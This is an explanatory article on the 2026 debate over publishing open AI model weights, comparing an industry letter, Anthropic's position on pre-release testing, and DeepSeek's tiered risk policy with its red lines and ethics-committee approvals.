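Attackers keep their copies of released weights in a crisis, just as hospitals do. The signatories expect open access to strengthen defence, but Anthropic's Amodei thinks the opposite is at least as likely. His main example is biology. He worries that a sufficiently capable model could help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon, while a defence would take years to develop and deliver even in the best case. He wants tests to settle such questions before release.

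Amodei's biological example is a warning about future capabilities, and laboratory trials with novices have not yet shown an effect of that size. The signatories have not shown that defenders gain more than attackers either. Defenders probably fare worse in biology than in software, because software is easier to patch.

Both sides also have commercial interests. Anthropic sells access to closed models, though Amodei denies wanting to protect its business from competition. Among the signatories, Nvidia sells the chips that run open models and Hugging Face distributes their weights.

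Publishing weights also takes a choice away from later governments. A government elected in ten years can't withdraw the copies, even if it knows far more about the model's dangers or has fewer doctors and police to deal with them.

Waiting a year does little to solve this, because a year of tests can't show whether hospitals and software companies will still be working decades from now. Suppose that even a model that passes its tests has a 5% chance of causing an extra loss of 60, many years later, because institutions have weakened by then. This reduces the value of publishing now from 3 to 0.3 and the value of waiting from 7.2 to 4.5. Waiting is still better by 4.2, but both values fall by the same amount because the tests don't reduce the later danger.

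The later effect could also be positive, depending on the model. If open copies helped people in the same crisis more than they helped attackers, the developer should count the effect as a gain. A gain seems more likely for a model that can explain medical treatment but adds little to anyone's ability to attack. If a model can find serious flaws in software that nobody repairs any longer, the loss could easily be larger than the gain.

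### What signatories and Anthropic want

In China Daily, the AI researcher Stephen Casper says that developers have many tools for making closed models safe, but that the main bottlenecks for open models include risk management and governance. The 2026 proposals differ mostly on what a developer should have to show before releasing a model's weights.

The signatories of the July letter oppose a ban on open weights. They accept that developers lose control of weights once they publish them and that modified versions are "difficult to trace or reverse". They ask the US government to give start-ups and researchers more computing power, pay for shared training data and evaluation tools, and avoid premature restrictions.

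The signatories also favour protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms". If this means harm that has already happened, it is a poor standard for an irreversible decision, because the evidence would come too late for the developer to act on it. If it includes harm demonstrated in tests, the signatories are closer to Anthropic's position than they appeared in the public argument.

According to Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic's open-weights silence after its own Fable 5 ban*, Anthropic was the only major AI lab that had not signed. But Amodei says in his statement that the company has never advocated a ban on open-weight models, and he calls those without dangerous capabilities "a public good". He argues that stopping American businesses from using Chinese open models would not stop criminals from using them.

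Amodei wants every sufficiently capable model, open or closed, to pass safety tests before release. He also wants to keep powerful chips out of China and stop the large-scale distillation of American models. He expects the chip controls to make it harder to train dangerous models that American law can't reach, which would reduce r in the example.

### DeepSeek's conditions

On 3 December 2026, DeepSeek published a 12-page summary of its risk policy, including specific conditions for releasing weights. ChinaTechNews reports that hosted access and open release need separate approvals, so DeepSeek could consider a model safe to host but not to publish. The company assigns each model a level in each of four areas: cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation, and loss of human control. It does not average the levels, because a model with a moderate average could still be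 among the most dangerous in one area.

| Level | Capability in the risk area | Conditions for publishing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | Standard evaluation |
| L2 | At least equal to the strongest open-weight model, but below the leading closed models | Red-line analysis, measures to reduce the risk, consideration of a phased release and approval by an ethics committee |
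| L3 | At least equal to the leading closed models | Red-line analysis showing a documented safety margin, and approval by the committee |

A red line is a level of risk that DeepSeek treats as unacceptable. Before publishing any model, the company tests it without the filters that run on its servers, to find out what a downloader could do with it.

The levels depend partly on what competitors do. A DeepSeek model at L2 today would drop to L1 if another company published a stronger one tomorrow, and would then no longer need the red-line analysis. This moving comparison lets risk build up in small steps. According to *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源* (程, 2026), a report by Cheng Qian for a Chinese technology site, DeepSeek partly addresses this by recording a model's cumulative contribution to risk as well as its marginal one. How much this helps depends on whether a high cumulative figure can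 stop the release of an L1 model.

DeepSeek can pause the release, switch to another version or remove the dangerous capabilities if the remaining risk is unacceptable, according to 凤凰网科技's *DeepSeek披露AI系统性风险管理政策，设模型开源红线* (2026). The ethics committee has at least seven members from the company's management, safety, legal, product and other teams, and can invite outside experts. ChinaTechNews adds that the people who evaluate a model must be independent of those who manage its release. But DeepSeek relies on expert judgement instead of fixed numerical limits and does not promise to publish its full safety-margin analyses, so outsiders would struggle to check a decision to publish an L3 model.

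The policy's status is also uncertain. On 4 December, a day after publication, 观察者网 noticed that the document was no longer on DeepSeek's website. The company may be correcting it or may have changed its mind. Weights released under a safety policy stay in circulation even if the developer withdraws the policy overnight.

### Planning for weaker institutions

Neither the July letter nor Anthropic's statement includes a plan for institutions weakening after a release. The signatories' argument about single points of failure gives a reason why open copies would be useful then, but not a way to limit their misuse. Anthropic's proposed tests would happen before release, when hospitals and software companies might still be working normally.

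Thinking Machines Lab comes closer to addressing the problem because it asks whether the surrounding "ecosystem" of defenders is ready as well as whether the model is safe. It observes that a model held back today can become less risky as that ecosystem changes. But defenders who are found ready before release can still lose their money or staff afterwards.

In its red-line analysis, DeepSeek considers where people will use a model and who might misuse it, so a change in either could alter the result. According to 程, the company monitors public reports and research about a model after its release and accepts reports of problems. This monitoring could reveal that a model had become more dangerous, but it would stop if the company closed.

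A developer could do more of this work before publishing. It could, for example, test the model against a hospital network that nobody has updated for two years, and refuse to publish if the result crossed a red line. It could also favour protections that need no later upkeep, such as filtered training data. DeepSeek's policy partly does this, since it prefers measures for L2 models that still work after release.
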